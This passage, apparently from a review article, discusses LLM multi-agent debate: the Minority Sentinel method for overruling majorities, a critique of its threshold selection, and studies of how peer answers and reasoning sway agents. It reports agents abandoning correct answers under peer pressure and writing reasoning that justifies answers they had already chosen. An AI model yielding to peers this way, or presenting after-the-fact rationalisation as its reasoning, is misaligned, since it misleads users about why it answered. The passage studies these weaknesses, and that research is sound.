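Another approach does not change the models but changes how the group reaches its answer. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debate 1,754 questions for two rounds. The models ended up split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of those (25.5%).

Minority Sentinel is a small classifier that decides when to side with the lone model. It uses 22 features of the debate log, such as how much agreement each side attracted and whether the minority brought new arguments. Eight of them come from GPT-4o's assessment of the reasoning on both sides. The classifier overruled 48 majorities, 39 correctly and 9 wrongly, which raised accuracy by 1.71 points from 74.3%. When GPT-4o read the debates and decided directly, it overruled 70 majorities correctly and 94 wrongly, and accuracy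 fell by 1.37 points.

The gain is probably somewhat inflated, because He and colleagues picked the confidence threshold that worked best for each dataset using the same predictions they then scored. A high enough threshold overrules almost nothing, so a positive result on all six datasets was nearly guaranteed. On one dataset, the gain comes from a single reversal. The best single threshold for all six gives a gain of 1.08 points.

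The method requires training questions with known answers. The lone dissenting model must also hold its answer until the final round, or there is no disagreement to examine. The method therefore complements attempts to make models more resistant but can't replace them.

### What the peers' reasoning adds

Hao and colleagues' results suggest that the reasons live peers offer mainly make them more persuasive, rather than helping a model tell a right majority from a wrong one. When an agent's right answer had survived the private retry but none of the other four copies shared it, the agent gave it up for a peer's wrong answer 68.4% of the time after seeing answers alone, and 95.9% of the time after reading the reasoning too. For wrong answers that no other copy shared, where at least one peer was right, reading the reasoning raised the correction rate from 60.1% to 75.8%. The first group contains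 only 98 answers, and a right answer that four copies of the same model all missed may well be a fluke, but the reasoning did not make these agents more selective about when to switch.

Part of the explanation may be that agents often change their answers before they reason. Batra and colleagues took agents that had changed their answers and made them answer immediately after reading what their peers wrote, before writing any reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B already gave the answer it would later argue for in 65.4% of cases, compared with 22.3% in private reflection. The other two models showed smaller gaps in the same direction. Much of the reasoning that agents write after reading their peers therefore seems to justify a choice they have already made. This supports having agents reason before they see anyone else's answer, as Hussain and Nielbo recommend.

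Live groups also show how often peers could help, which scripted tests cannot. When a model in Hao and colleagues' study was still wrong after a private retry, none of its four peers was right in 49.2% of cases, and a majority of them were right in only 11.3%. These shares correspond to c in the earlier formula for accuracy among peers, and they differ greatly from the even mix of right and wrong majorities that many scripted tests use. They come from copies of one model on questions where the copies disagreed, so a group of different models could produce quite different shares.

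A live debate can't separate the peers' influence from the difficulty of the question, because a hard question misleads the agent and its peers together. To separate the two, Hao and colleagues had to go back to scripted answers. They took 250 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and varied how many of four peers were right. Final accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

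Hussain and Nielbo's test left open whether a correct dissenter helps when it contradicts the model, because their dissenter always repeated the model's own answer. The step from no correct peers to one suggests that it can. Here the dissenter contradicted both the model and three peers who agreed on a different wrong answer, and it still added 8.4 points. Adding a second correct peer, which ended the wrong answer's majority, produced a much larger gain.
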